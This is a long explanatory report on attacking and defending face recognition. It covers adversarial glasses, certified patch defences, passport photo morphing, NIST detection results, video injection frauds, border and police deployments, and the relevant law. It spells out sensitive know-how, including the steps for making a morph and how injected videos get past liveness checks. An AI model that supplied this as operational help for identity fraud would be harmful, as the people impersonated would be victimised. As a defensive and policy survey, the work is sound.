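One such method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to a photo many times and returns the most common answer. Its guarantee covers faint changes up to a certain total size. In tests by Wu and colleagues, smoothing raised a classifier's accuracy against faint changes from 3% to 83%. But glasses attacks change the photo far more than the guarantee allows for, and accuracy with smoothing was below 20% against even fairly weak ones and often close to zero against strong ones.

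PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, gives a guarantee for patches. It uses a set of masks large enough and close enough together that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. The method, called double masking, works as follows:

1. The program applies each mask to the photo separately and asks the classifier for a name.
2. If all the names agree, it returns that name.
3. If they disagree, it takes each masked photo that gave a minority name and applies every mask to it again.
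4. If a minority name stays the same under every second mask, the program returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority name.

Suppose the wearer is Anna and a sticker makes the classifier output "Ben". When a first-round mask covers the sticker, the classifier outputs "Anna". If "Anna" is the minority answer, the sticker stays covered in the second round, so the answer doesn't change and the program returns it. If "Ben" is the minority answer, one of the second-round masks covers the sticker and changes the output to "Anna", so the program rejects "Ben" and returns "Anna".

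This works only if the classifier recognises Anna with any two masks on her unattacked photo. With 36 masks, the developer has to check 630 pairs, plus the 36 masks on their own. If the classifier answers "Anna" every time, no patch that fits under a mask can change the final answer for that photo.

Liu and colleagues note that PatchCleanser works with any classifier but has difficulty with large patches. Glasses are especially difficult because, although the frame is thin, a rectangular mask that hides all of it also hides the eyes and perhaps the eyebrows. Two such masks may leave too little of the face for the classifier to recognise anyone.

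### Why matching unseen people is harder to certify

The guarantee for Anna applies to a fixed list of names. When a system compares embeddings, the result also depends on the threshold and the stored photo, so an operator who enrols a new person or changes the threshold would have to check the guarantee again. In a search of a large gallery, the guarantee must hold for every entry.

Masking could still protect a one-to-one check. A gate could accept a face only if it matches the stored photo under every mask:

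minimum over masks k of similarity(f(masked photo k), f(stored photo)) ≥ τ

If one mask hides the impersonator's whole sticker, the sticker's pattern can't affect the score under that mask. Suppose the impersonator scores 0.60 under most masks but 0.10 under the one that hides the sticker. The gate rejects them because 0.10 is below its threshold of 0.37, and no other pattern in the same place would change that.

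The same rule would reject a genuine traveller whose score falls to 0.35 when a mask covers their eyes. It would also make dodging easier, because a single low score is enough to prevent a match. A watchlist search would need the opposite rule, raising an alarm if any masked photo matched. But with 36 masks, each stranger would have up to 36 chances of being falsely matched.

These are arguments about how such a system would behave, not experimental results. The PatchCleanser guarantee does not cover whether a stranger wearing printed glasses can be matched to someone who was not in the classifier's training data.

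### Measures outside the network

Operators can add defences without changing the recognition network. The table shows which attacks each defence should hinder and how strong the evidence is.

| Measure | Main attacks affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Impersonation | Tests with printed glasses |
| Removing accessories | Glasses, hats and masks | Mostly reasoning |
| Several angles | Patterns that work only from the front | Tests with mixed results |
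| Attempt limit | Impersonation that rarely succeeds | Calculation |
| Second factor, such as a passcode | Impersonation | Reasoning |
| Human operator | Conspicuous objects and poor likenesses | Reasoning and an online study of frame patterns |

A stricter threshold has the most direct evidence, since requiring a minimum probability cut impersonation nearly in half in the 2019 study. It also made the classifiers reject genuine photos, at rates that varied greatly between networks. The larger VGG classifier accepted 98% of genuine photos at its threshold, but the larger OpenFace classifier accepted only 59%.

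Taking off an accessory removes its pattern, and the 2016 networks recognised all three wearers without their glasses. But a rule that people must remove glasses and hats does not cover makeup or a small sticker. Unattended gates would also need software to check that people follow the rule, and attackers could target that software too.

Asking people to show their face from several angles helps if the attack works only from the front. A large turn of the head made the dodging patches by Wei and colleagues fail in most frames, but a smaller turn made the impersonation stickers by Shen and colleagues more effective. An attacker who knows which angles the system requires can design the attack for those angles.

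Limiting the number of attempts reduces the chance that an unreliable impersonation eventually succeeds, as calculated earlier, but it hardly affects an attack that works on the first try.

With a second factor, the attacker has to defeat two separate checks. If an impersonation works 60% of the time and the attacker has three guesses at a random four-digit code, the chance of passing both is 0.6 × 3/10,000, or about 0.02%. This assumes that the system always requires both and that the attacker has not watched the owner type the code. On a phone that accepts either a face or a code, the code adds no protection against a false match.

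A human operator may notice a printed frame, although the most convincing patterns in the 2019 study were often mistaken for real ones. Impersonation glasses are designed to change the network's embedding, and to a person the wearer may still look nothing like the target. An operator who compares the traveller with the passport photo could therefore catch the mismatch even if the glasses look ordinary, but one who only sees a green light has little reason to check.

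## How can one passport photo match two people?

A morph is a photo blended from two people's faces so that it matches both. An accomplice applies for a passport in their own name and submits the morph as their photo. If the passport office accepts it, the second person can travel on a real passport with a valid chip. Ngan and Grother (2025) call this a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance for operators. The traveller needs no disguise because the manipulation happens earlier, at enrolment, whereas glasses, masks and makeup have to fool the software while the wearer is in front of the camera.

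A liveness check at the border doesn't stop the attack, because the traveller's face is live and undisguised. The illusion that Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested also blends two faces, but it does so in front of the camera and doesn't alter the stored photo.

### Making a morph

The classical method works on ordinary photos and needs no face recognition model:

1. A program finds the same landmarks in both photos, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose.
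2. It calculates a position between each pair of landmarks and warps both photos until their landmarks sit there.
3. It blends the colours of the two warped photos, pixel by pixel.
4. The attacker may retouch the result.

If a and b are the positions of a landmark in photos A and B, the second and third steps are

landmark position = (1 − α) × a + α × b

pixel value = (1 − α) × (warped A) + α × (warped B)

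The number α sets the second person's share of the blend. With α = 0.5, a nose tip at (100, 120) in one photo and (108, 116) in the other moves to (104, 118), and brightness values of 180 and 140 average to 160. Without the warping, the blend would show two overlapping noses.

The landmarks never fit perfectly, so traces of both faces can remain around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows. Ngan and Grother show that retouching the image, then printing and scanning it, can remove some or all of these traces. They add that morphing tools are easy to find and require little expertise.

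The software can blend any two faces, but an alert official would probably notice that a blend of a man and a woman doesn't look much like either. Two people of the same sex and of similar age and race make a more convincing morph. Morphs of siblings or twins are even harder to detect.

Newer methods use face generators. With a generative adversarial network (GAN) such as StyleGAN, the program finds a latent vector for each person, averages the two vectors and generates a face from the average. Diffusion models can also generate a face by combining encoded versions of two faces. Because the generator draws a single new face, it doesn't leave a double outline, although it may leave other traces.

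A generated face can look flawless and still not resemble both people enough. *Arc2Morph* (2026) addresses this by generating the morph from representations of the two people's identities. The paper reports that its morphs fool recognition systems about as well as landmark morphs, sometimes better, and clearly better than morphs from earlier deep-learning methods. This implies that the older landmark technique had remained more dangerous than those earlier deep-learning methods.

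### Why the midpoint can match both people

As we saw earlier, a face halfway between two people whose embeddings are at right angles scores about 0.71 with both. More generally, if the two people's similarity to each other is s, the midpoint's similarity to each is

√((1 + s)/2)

A morph of two people's faces can match both of them because its embedding lies between theirs, close enough to each that they match it with their ordinary faces. This requires a smaller shift than impersonation with printed glasses, which have to move the wearer's embedding all the way from their own face to near the target's.

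Real morphs fall short of 0.71 for two reasons. First, the program averages pictures, and a network's embedding of an averaged picture is not the average of the two embeddings. Part of the morph's embedding points in directions unrelated to either person. Second, the border camera takes a new photo, which differs from the one used in the morph in age, lighting and expression.

We can estimate the combined effect. Suppose the morph's embedding has a similarity of 0.7 to the ideal midpoint, and each traveller's new photo has a similarity of 0.7 to the photo used in the morph. If the deviations are unrelated to each other and to the two original embeddings, the similarities multiply:

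0.7 × 0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.35

At the threshold of 0.37 given earlier for some recent models, this morph would narrowly fail for both people. If the attacker chose an accomplice with a similarity of 0.3 to themselves, the midpoint would score 0.81 instead of 0.71, and the result would be about 0.40, enough for both to pass. A look-alike accomplice therefore helps against software as well as officials.

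A morph can resemble one person more than the other. If the two people's face embeddings are at right angles, an ideal morph 30 degrees from the accomplice would have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the accomplice and 0.50 with the traveller. An attacker might prefer this if a clerk at the passport office compares the photo with the accomplice.

A stricter threshold would stop some morphs, but it would also reject some genuine travellers. In the example, a genuine traveller with an unmanipulated photo scores about 0.7, while a traveller using an ideal morph scores 0.7 × 0.71, or about 0.50. A threshold of 0.6 would separate the two. But a passport photo can be ten years old, and a genuine traveller whose score had dropped to 0.55 with age would fail.

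### How vulnerable is current software?

Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014) introduced the attack to the research literature in *The Magic Passport*. Their abstract describes a wanted criminal who wants to fly but can't use his own passport, and calls a friend. According to the University of Twente's *Face morphing*, the paper demonstrated the problem with automated face recognition software. Ferrara and Franco (2022) write that several later studies confirmed the attack.

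NIST now measures it regularly. NIST's *FATE MORPH* reports the share of morphs that match both contributors, at a threshold that gives a false match rate of one in 10,000. A morph counts only if

minimum of (similarity to A, similarity to B) ≥ τ

Suppose one morph scores 0.60 with A and 0.20 with B, and another scores 0.42 and 0.40. At a threshold of 0.37, only the second matches both people. The first has nearly the same average score, but B could not use a passport with that photo.

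Grother, Ngan and Watson write in *State of the Art in Biometrics* that every modern algorithm NIST had tested was vulnerable to morphs, as were the operational systems that parts of the US government had tested. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Ngan showed results in 2026 for five leading developers whose software had become much better at recognising ordinary photos over seven years, but whose resistance to morphs had improved little or not at all.

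One likely reason is that developers have made their software tolerate ageing, poor lighting and turned heads. A morph resembles an unflattering photo of the traveller, so the same tolerance helps it pass. A low false match rate offers little protection, because it describes comparisons with strangers, and a morph contains part of the traveller's own face. Ngan hopes that software able to tell twins apart would also solve the morphing problem. Such software would need to reject matches over much smaller differences between faces.

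### Detecting a morph from one photo

A passport office that receives a new application may have only the submitted photo to check. Single-image detection looks for traces of manipulation in that photo. For example, every camera leaves its own pattern of faint noise, and a morph made from photos taken with two cameras contains a mixture of both patterns. Christoph Busch, a biometrics researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes this approach in Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*. Single-image detection can also use skin texture and the geometry of the eyes.

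Morphs are hard to detect because different morphing software leaves different traces. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at thresholds that falsely flagged 1% of genuine photos. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own technique.

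After the photos were printed and scanned, most of the detectors flagged nearly everything, including genuine photos, and the Bologna detector missed many morphs it had caught in digital form. This test is realistic because many passport offices accept printed photos by post and scan them. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) still describes single-image detectors as fragile under these conditions.

Detectors can score much better in their developers' own tests. For a detector built on ArcFace, *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports an average equal error rate (where the rates of missed morphs and false alarms are equal) of 3.58% across several morphing methods. The developers assembled the training data themselves, whereas NIST tests detectors on photos developers have never seen, including morphs made by methods it keeps secret.

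### Comparing the passport with a live photo

At a border, the software also has a new photo of the traveller. Differential detection compares this photo with the one in the passport to check whether the passport photo also contains someone else's face. It relies mainly on identity rather than on traces left by particular morphing software, so it works better on unfamiliar morphs.

One version tries to undo the blend. If a morph is an even mixture of A and B, then

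A = 2 × morph − B

In the earlier example, the pixel has a brightness of 160 in the morph and 140 in the live photo of the traveller, so it should be 180 in a photo of the accomplice. Repeating this subtraction across the whole face would produce a picture of the accomplice, or of the traveller if the passport is genuine. Real photos differ in lighting and head position, so simple subtraction works poorly and researchers train neural networks instead. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes one such system from the University of Twente, and NIST has added a test for such systems.

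*Face Re-morphing* (2026) blends the passport photo with the live photo and measures how much the cosine similarity changes. The change tended to differ consistently between morphs and genuine photos, across several morphing methods and recognition networks. Other researchers use the short videos that some border gates record, which lets the software ignore blurred frames.

The table brings together NIST's results. The 2025 figures come from NIST's announcement of its guidance, and the 2026 figure comes from Ngan's presentation.

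| Type of detection | Genuine photos falsely flagged | Morphs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Single image, most detectors, 2020 | 1% | More than 88% |
| Single image, familiar software, best case, 2025 | 1% | As low as 0% |
| Single image, unfamiliar software, 2025 | Not stated | Can be well over 60% |
| Differential, best detector, 2020 | 10% | 16% or less |
| Differential, best cases, 2025 | Not stated | 10% to 28% |
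| Differential, one leading detector, 2026 | 1% | About 28% |

The 2026 detector is far better than anything available in 2020, but most of its alarms would still be false. If a million travellers passed through a border and 100 of them carried morphed passports, the detector would catch about 72 of them and falsely flag about 10,000 other people, so only one alarm in 140 would be correct. NIST's current comparison table uses a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would still produce about 3,000 false alarms. Ngan suggests running the detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

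### What NIST advises operators to do

Ngan and Grother recommend setting the detector according to the risk and the number of staff available to investigate. For example, if a passport office receives 5,000 applications a day and its staff can review 15 suspicious ones, it can tolerate a false alarm rate of 0.3%. An office that expects more fraud could accept more alarms and send flagged applicants to have a new photo taken in person.

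Border gates can tolerate fewer false alarms from morph detection because they already reject some genuine travellers. An operator could offset these false alarms by loosening the face match slightly, but this could admit more impostors. It could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photos themselves.

After an alarm at the border, an officer can take a new, high-quality photo of the traveller and compare three similarity scores. Suppose the two photos taken that day score 0.85 with each other, but the new one scores only 0.50 with the passport photo. If genuine passports of that age normally score at least 0.65, the low score is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because injury, surgery or rapid ageing can also lower it. The officer can look for moles, scars or ear shapes that appear in only one photo, and check fingerprints if the passport contains them.

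A passport office can also search its own database. When someone renews a passport with a genuine photo, their earlier photos should come up first with very high scores. A search with a morph also returns earlier photos, but with lower scores, and it may return photos of both people. Many offices already run such searches to detect duplicate applications, so this may not require new software. The search can't identify an accomplice who has never had a photo in the database, but a lower score for the applicant may still reveal the morph.

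### How well do people spot morphs?

A border guard normally knows neither person in a morphed photo, so the morph looks like just another stranger, whereas most people would recognise a blend of two famous politicians. Schwarz, Schwarz and Creutzburg (2022) write in *Improving detection of manipulated passport photos* that research has found morphs difficult to distinguish from genuine photos by eye. They propose a one-week course for border inspectors.

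Border guards can detect a morphed photo by spotting traces of manipulation or by seeing that it doesn't quite match the traveller. *Humans Vs. Algorithms* tests both abilities in a simulated border control that includes morphs with visible faults, and compares people's errors with those of algorithms. It argues that guards need help from software.

Even without morphs, people vary greatly in how well they compare faces. Grother and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which forensic examiners and people with a natural talent for recognising faces performed about equally well as groups, though ability varied widely within each group. They leave open whether training makes staff better at detecting morphs over time.

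iMARS, an EU research project, surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries. According to Biometric Update, about half had never found a morph, the other half had found between one and five, and people rather than software had discovered most of them. This doesn't show that people are good at detecting morphs, because few agencies had detection software, as far as is known, and the survey couldn't count morphs that everyone missed.

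### The activist's passport and the police cases

In 2018, as part of a campaign against mass surveillance, a member of the German activist group Peng! applied for a passport with a photo that blended her face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The passport office issued it. The activist, who used the pseudonym Billie Hoffman, told Vice that officials never mentioned fraud. The case showed that a blended photo could get through a real application process, but Mogherini did not try to travel on the passport, so it is unknown whether a border gate would have accepted her.

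Smugglers have used morphs for actual travel. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) cites a September 2021 Slovenian police report of more than 40 cases in 12 months at Ljubljana airport. Albanian citizens were travelling on Slovenian passports whose photos blended their own face with the Slovenian holder's. The sellers offered the passport together with a route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw.

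Science Norway reports that more than 1,000 morphed passports have been discovered in Europe. Grother and colleagues give the same total and attribute it to a 2020 presentation by Busch, who was also Science Norway's main source, so the two counts are probably not independent. The total also looks high beside the iMARS survey, whose answers add up to about 50 cases at most. But the survey covered only 20 agencies, and the Slovenian police alone found over 40 cases in a year. Ngan and Grother say the true number of morphs is unknown and note that ordinary border and immigration work uncovered the confirmed cases.

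### Taking the photo under supervision

The most reliable remedy is to stop applicants from submitting their own photos. If an official takes the picture at the passport office, the applicant cannot blend it with anyone else's. Grother and colleagues list Norway and Sweden as countries that already did this, and Finland and France as countries that used certified photographers. They describe the US passport process, which accepted printed photos by post, as open to manipulation.

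Germany changed its law in December 2020 because of morphing, according to the German Federal Government's *Effectively preventing manipulation*. Under the main rule, in effect since May 1, 2025, applicants for passports and identity cards can no longer bring a paper photo, as the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Current topics of Federal Ministry of the Interior* explains. They can have the picture taken at the office or by a photographer who sends it digitally.

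A photographer uploads the picture to a secure cloud service and gives the applicant a printed code. The applicant takes the code to the office, which uses it to download the picture, according to an information sheet from the German Federal Ministry of the Interior (2025). The applicant therefore never handles the image file.

A dishonest photographer could still upload a morph, which is why Ngan and Grother recommend vetting photographers and their staff. An unattended photo booth needs a liveness check, because someone could hold a tablet showing a morph in front of its camera. Fraunhofer IGD also warns in *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* that digital photos alone don't solve the problem, although it develops detection software and so has an interest in saying so.

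The new rules also don't apply to passports already issued. A ten-year passport issued in April 2025 with a morphed photo remains valid until 2035. German border gates must also handle passports from countries that still let applicants supply their own photos.

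## What is at stake in phone unlock, payments, border control and policing?

The value of an attack depends on the setting. A morphed passport, for example, helps only where someone checks passports. The table describes typical conditions, which vary between products and operators.

| | Phone unlock | Payment or remote identity check | Border gate | Live police camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Verification | Usually verification | Verification, sometimes with a search of earlier records | Identification against a watchlist |
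| Sensors | Front camera, on some phones with infrared depth sensing | Shop terminal or the customer's own phone | Camera, passport reader and often a fingerprint scanner | Video camera |
| Who supervises | Nobody | Shop staff or nobody | Usually an officer nearby | Officers who check each alert |
| Attempts | A few before the phone asks for a passcode | The operator decides | A few before an officer takes over | Every frame gives the police another chance |
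| What else the attacker needs | The phone | The victim's account or identity details | A passport | Nothing |
| Harm from impersonation | Access to the owner's data and apps | Theft or fraud in the victim's name | Entry under a false identity | Suspicion falls on someone else |
| Harm from dodging | The owner has to type the passcode | A second account under another name | A second identity goes unnoticed | A wanted person walks past |

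### Phones with and without depth sensing

To get past face unlock, a thief needs the phone, a usable photo of the owner and an object that fools the system within a few tries. iPhones require the passcode after five failed matches, and Android's rules for phone makers require a pause of at least 30 seconds after five failures. A thief who succeeds may reach the owner's messages and any app that doesn't require a second check, but each stolen phone exposes only one owner.

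Some phones measure the shape of the face with structured light. A small projector casts infrared dots onto the face, and an infrared camera beside it records where they land. The nearer a surface is, the more its dot shifts:

dot shift = f × b / z

Here z is the distance to the surface, b is the gap between projector and camera, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a gap of 25 millimetres and a focal length of 600 pixels, a dot on a cheek 400 millimetres away shifts by 37.5 pixels. A dot on the tip of the nose, 20 millimetres closer, shifts by 39.5 pixels. On a flat photo held 400 millimetres away, every dot shifts by 37.5 pixels, so the phone can detect that the surface is flat.

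Depth sensing probably explains why RealAI's printed glasses unlocked 19 Android phones but not an iPhone. In 2019 tests by Kneron, a San Diego face recognition company, masks also failed against Apple's and Huawei's systems. Identity Week attributes their failure to structured light, a form of depth sensing. Depth sensing is not a complete defence, however. The resin pieces in the AT3D experiments, which changed the shape of the face as well as its colours, apparently unlocked at least one phone with a depth camera.

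### Paying with a copied face

*Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* (Roberts, 2019) reports that Kneron's team used high-quality 3D masks to make purchases at AliPay and WeChat terminals in Asian shops. The masks, made by specialist mask makers in Japan, copied a real face and had no optimised pattern. Kneron thought that such fraud was unlikely to become widespread but could threaten rich or famous people.

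Reports differ on whose face the mask showed. Inquirer Technology's *Facial recognition tech fooled by AI company using masks, photos* (2019) describes a tester wearing a mask of his own face. If that account is correct, the terminal charged the right person, and the test showed a weak liveness check but not a theft. Roberts reports only that the system already held an image of the person whose face the mask copied, which could be true whether that person was the tester or someone else.

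### Why a fake video can be easier than a mask

In a remote identity check, the customer controls the camera. The bank or government app gets pictures from the phone and sends them to a server. In an injection attack, someone who controls the phone replaces the camera's pictures with a prepared video.

The attacker avoids printing errors, glare and slipping frames, and can edit the video before contacting the service. The video can show the victim's own face, so the network matches it without any adversarial pattern. A pattern, if the attacker uses one, can cover the whole picture and include changes too faint to reproduce on something worn. The attacker can also reuse the same equipment against other victims.

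Chinese prosecutors described such a case in 2021. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a group bought personal information and high-definition photos on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photos into videos in which the people appeared to nod, shake their heads, blink and open their mouths. A modified phone then sent these videos to the government's identity check without turning on its camera.

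The group used the false identities to register a shell company and issue fake tax invoices with a total face value of 500 million yuan (about 76 million US dollars), which is not the amount the group earned or the tax the state lost. Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports, citing the district's prosecutors, that a court jailed two people and fined them up to 70,000 yuan.

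A later case in Nanjing involved much less money. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan, about 700 yuan per account, and received a four-and-a-half-year prison sentence. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so some details may be inaccurate.

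Some face-swapping frauds involve no face recognition. TechNode (2023), citing police in Fuzhou, reported that a fraudster took over someone's WeChat account, imitated their face in a video call and persuaded a businessman to transfer 4.3 million yuan. The video fooled a person, so the case is not evidence of how well software would have resisted it.

A liveness check that looks for paper or silicone may accept an injected video, because the video can show an ordinary living face. The service also has to check that the video comes from a real camera on an unmodified phone. Asking the user to make a random movement helps only if the attacker can't generate that movement quickly enough.

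### Border gates and the Kneron dispute

At an automated border gate, an officer often supervises several lanes, and travellers who fail the face match go to a staffed desk. Repeated failures therefore draw attention to an impersonator. The impersonator also needs the passport of the person they imitate, unless they have a morphed passport.

Supervision affects which disguises are practical. Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* points out that a T-shirt with a printed face is easier to make than a 3D silicone mask and easier to hide from staff than a paper mask. At an unattended gate, the attacker doesn't need to hide the T-shirt or the paper mask.

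Kneron's best-known result comes from Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, but accounts of it conflict. Roberts writes that the team fooled a self-boarding terminal with a photo on a phone screen. Entrepreneur's *Paper Masks Are Fooling Facial Recognition Software* describes a printed mask at a passport-control gate. The difference matters because fooling a boarding terminal gets someone onto a plane under another name, while fooling passport control gets them across a border.

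Schiphol did not answer Roberts' questions, and his article doesn't say how many attempts were made or how many failed. Kneron was developing its own face recognition, so it had a commercial interest in showing that other systems were weak. The test suggests that one terminal had a poor liveness check in 2019, but it is weak evidence about today's border gates. It also provides no evidence about adversarial glasses, because in either version the attack used a copy of a face.

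### The EU Entry/Exit System

The EU now collects faces and fingerprints from most short-stay visitors. Its Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps for non-EU nationals staying up to 90 days in any 180-day period. The European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026) announced that the system was fully operational from April 10, 2026, at the EU's external border crossings, except in Cyprus and Ireland. eu-LISA, which runs the central system, lists facial images and fingerprints among the data the system records.

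The EU's border system checks fingerprints as well as faces, which makes an attack on face recognition less useful. The Brussels Times' *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks* reports that border officers or machines compare both with stored records at each crossing. It describes a traveller in Romania whose biometric data revealed two identities with separate documents. Glasses that changed this traveller's face embedding would still have left the fingerprints as evidence.

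In practice, the system does not always collect this data. Countries could suspend biometric checks during a 150-day grace period that ended on September 6, 2026. *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* (Corry, 2026) reports that nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, received informal permission to delay full enforcement at busy airports, with no new deadline. Officers who skip biometric registration can still inspect the passport, but the system gains no new face image or fingerprints to compare on the next trip.

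Pressure to shorten queues continues. Biometric Update's *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* reports waits of up to five hours and a proposal in October 2026 to make temporary suspensions a permanent option. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES* reports that Tourism Manifesto, an alliance of more than 80 travel organisations, also asked the EU in a later open letter to allow suspensions again.

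The airlines and airports also want more automated gates and better tools for registering before arrival. Both could help with queues, but fewer officers might then see the traveller when a camera takes the reference photo. Someone who wore an adversarial object while enrolling could store an altered face for later comparisons. A supervised photo and a fingerprint check would reduce this risk.

UA.News' *Commissioner Brunner calls for airport queues to be eliminated by Christmas* reports nearly 230 million recorded entries and exits and about 80,000 refusals. These figures can't show how often someone fooled the face check, because border officers refuse people for many reasons, such as expired documents, and a successful impersonation counts as an ordinary entry.

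### Live cameras in Britain

The Metropolitan Police in London compares the faces of passers-by with photos, mostly taken in custody, of about 17,000 people on a watchlist, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. Most deployments use cameras on a marked van. In October 2025, the force also fixed 15 cameras to street furniture in Croydon, south London. It told Computer Weekly that these run only during operations with officers present (*Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*). The force plans to use fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

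The table's figures on Croydon come from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and those on two other forces come from its *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, six months | 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, 20 deployments | 406,001 | 26 | About 15,600 |
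| Suffolk, three deployments | 82,590 | 4 | About 20,600 |

Police made two of the four Suffolk arrests during a deployment in which the software produced no alerts, so those two did not result from a face match.

The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. If the software compared each face with a watchlist of 17,000, it made about 51 billion comparisons and produced roughly one false alert per 5 billion. This estimate is rough because the size of the watchlist may have varied, but it suggests a strict match threshold, which makes dodging easier.

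Police can count alerts and arrests, but not the people on the watchlist whom the cameras failed to recognise. If the cameras normally recognise 80% of the people on the watchlist, and half of those people start using makeup that lowers their recognition rate to 10%, the overall rate would fall to 45%. The police would see fewer alerts but couldn't tell from the alerts alone whether people were evading recognition or fewer people on the watchlist were walking past.

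### Searches of stored images

Police also search stored photos for a face from a security camera. They can choose the best frame and examine a list of candidates, so someone trying to avoid a match has to remain unrecognisable in every usable frame. For a burglar who only wants to hide, an ordinary hood or mask is simpler than an adversarial attack.

An impersonator could direct suspicion at somebody else. Biometric Update describes the January 2026 arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. Officers made their own visual comparison before arresting him, and police held him for nearly ten hours. Nobody had tried to imitate him, but the case shows that human review doesn't always correct a false match.

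American police have made similar mistakes. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a face recognition search wrongly linked him to a shop theft. A 2024 settlement bars the city's police from arresting anyone based on a face search alone. This rule would also help an innocent person whom an attacker impersonated, as long as the other evidence was independent of the search.

### Have criminals used an optimised accessory?

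The frauds described here relied on bought photos, prepared videos or face-swapping software. None required printed glasses or another accessory with an optimised pattern, but these few cases don't show that criminals have never used one.

A lack of reports would also be weak evidence that such attacks have not occurred. A successful impersonation may look like a normal login, and successful dodging produces no alert. Investigators may record patterned glasses as a disguise. In the tax-invoice case, the public learned how the attack worked partly because a suspect explained it. If 50 crimes had involved optimised accessories and each had a 1% chance of producing a report that identified the method, the chance of no such report would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

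The effort these crimes take is a better reason to expect them to be uncommon. A worn object has to fool a particular system in front of its camera, while an attacker who injects video can work from home and reuse the method with another victim's photo. This applies mainly to remote fraud and is less reassuring about a targeted attack on an unattended door or a stolen phone.

### What the law requires

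Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Printed glasses fit that description. The article doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks or prescribe a particular test.

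The duty covers only some uses of face recognition. The Act lists remote biometric identification, such as a watchlist search, as high-risk, but excludes verification used only to confirm a claimed identity. Phone unlock and ordinary payment checks therefore generally fall outside the duty, even though impersonating someone to pass them can be profitable. Another entry on the list covers systems that identify people in border control, but exempts the verification of travel documents. A gate that only compares a traveller with their passport is probably exempt, while a system that searches for identities the traveller used earlier probably is not.

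These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses on this list and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into certain regulated products. The original Act set a deadline of the end of 2030 for existing AI components of large EU border databases, including the Entry/Exit System, to comply.

Britain, which is outside the EU, is planning its own law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) proposes a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. The plan would also require independent tests for bias by age, gender or race, but the announcement mentions no test against deliberate evasion. A system could pass the bias tests and still be easy to fool with makeup.

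### Should people be free to dodge the cameras?

Privacy advocates object that live cameras scan everyone, including people the police have no reason to suspect. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, argues that this normalises mass surveillance. It supported a court challenge by Shaun Thompson, a community worker. In 2024 the software confused him with his brother, and officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The High Court dismissed the challenge on April 21, 2026, finding that the police force's revised policy set sufficient legal limits on its use of the cameras.

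Police use of face recognition can discourage people from attending a protest even when it is legal. In May 2026, London police used live face recognition at a protest for the first time, during an anti-immigration march. In India, where an actor's makeup advice to protesters spread online, the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a challenge to the Delhi Police's use of face recognition on demonstrators. The Indian Express notes that the country's data protection law has no dedicated rules on police watchlists, match thresholds or independent audits.

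Advocates can also argue that dodging doesn't depend on trusting the police. London police say they immediately delete the biometric data of people who do not match, but a passer-by can't check this. Wei and colleagues point out that altering one's appearance prevents an identifiable image from existing, whereas blurring a recorded face requires trust in whoever holds the recording.

A watchlist's purposes can also expand. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* describes plans to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement. Many of those who submitted the 13,845 responses to the government's consultation wanted use of the technology to remain exceptional. The Home Office's policy for immigration officers says that the public has no legal duty to cooperate with a scan, according to Legit.ng's *UK Issues 1 Tougher Visa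 Rule for Foreigners Living In Country*.

Police defend live face recognition by pointing to the people it helps them find. The Straits Times reports about 2,500 arrests in London since the start of 2024, including suspects in violent and sexual crimes. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the force's use of live recognition, described a convicted paedophile who was sent back to prison after the cameras identified him holding an eight-year-old girl's hand. Makeup that hides a protester from the cameras could equally hide someone like him.

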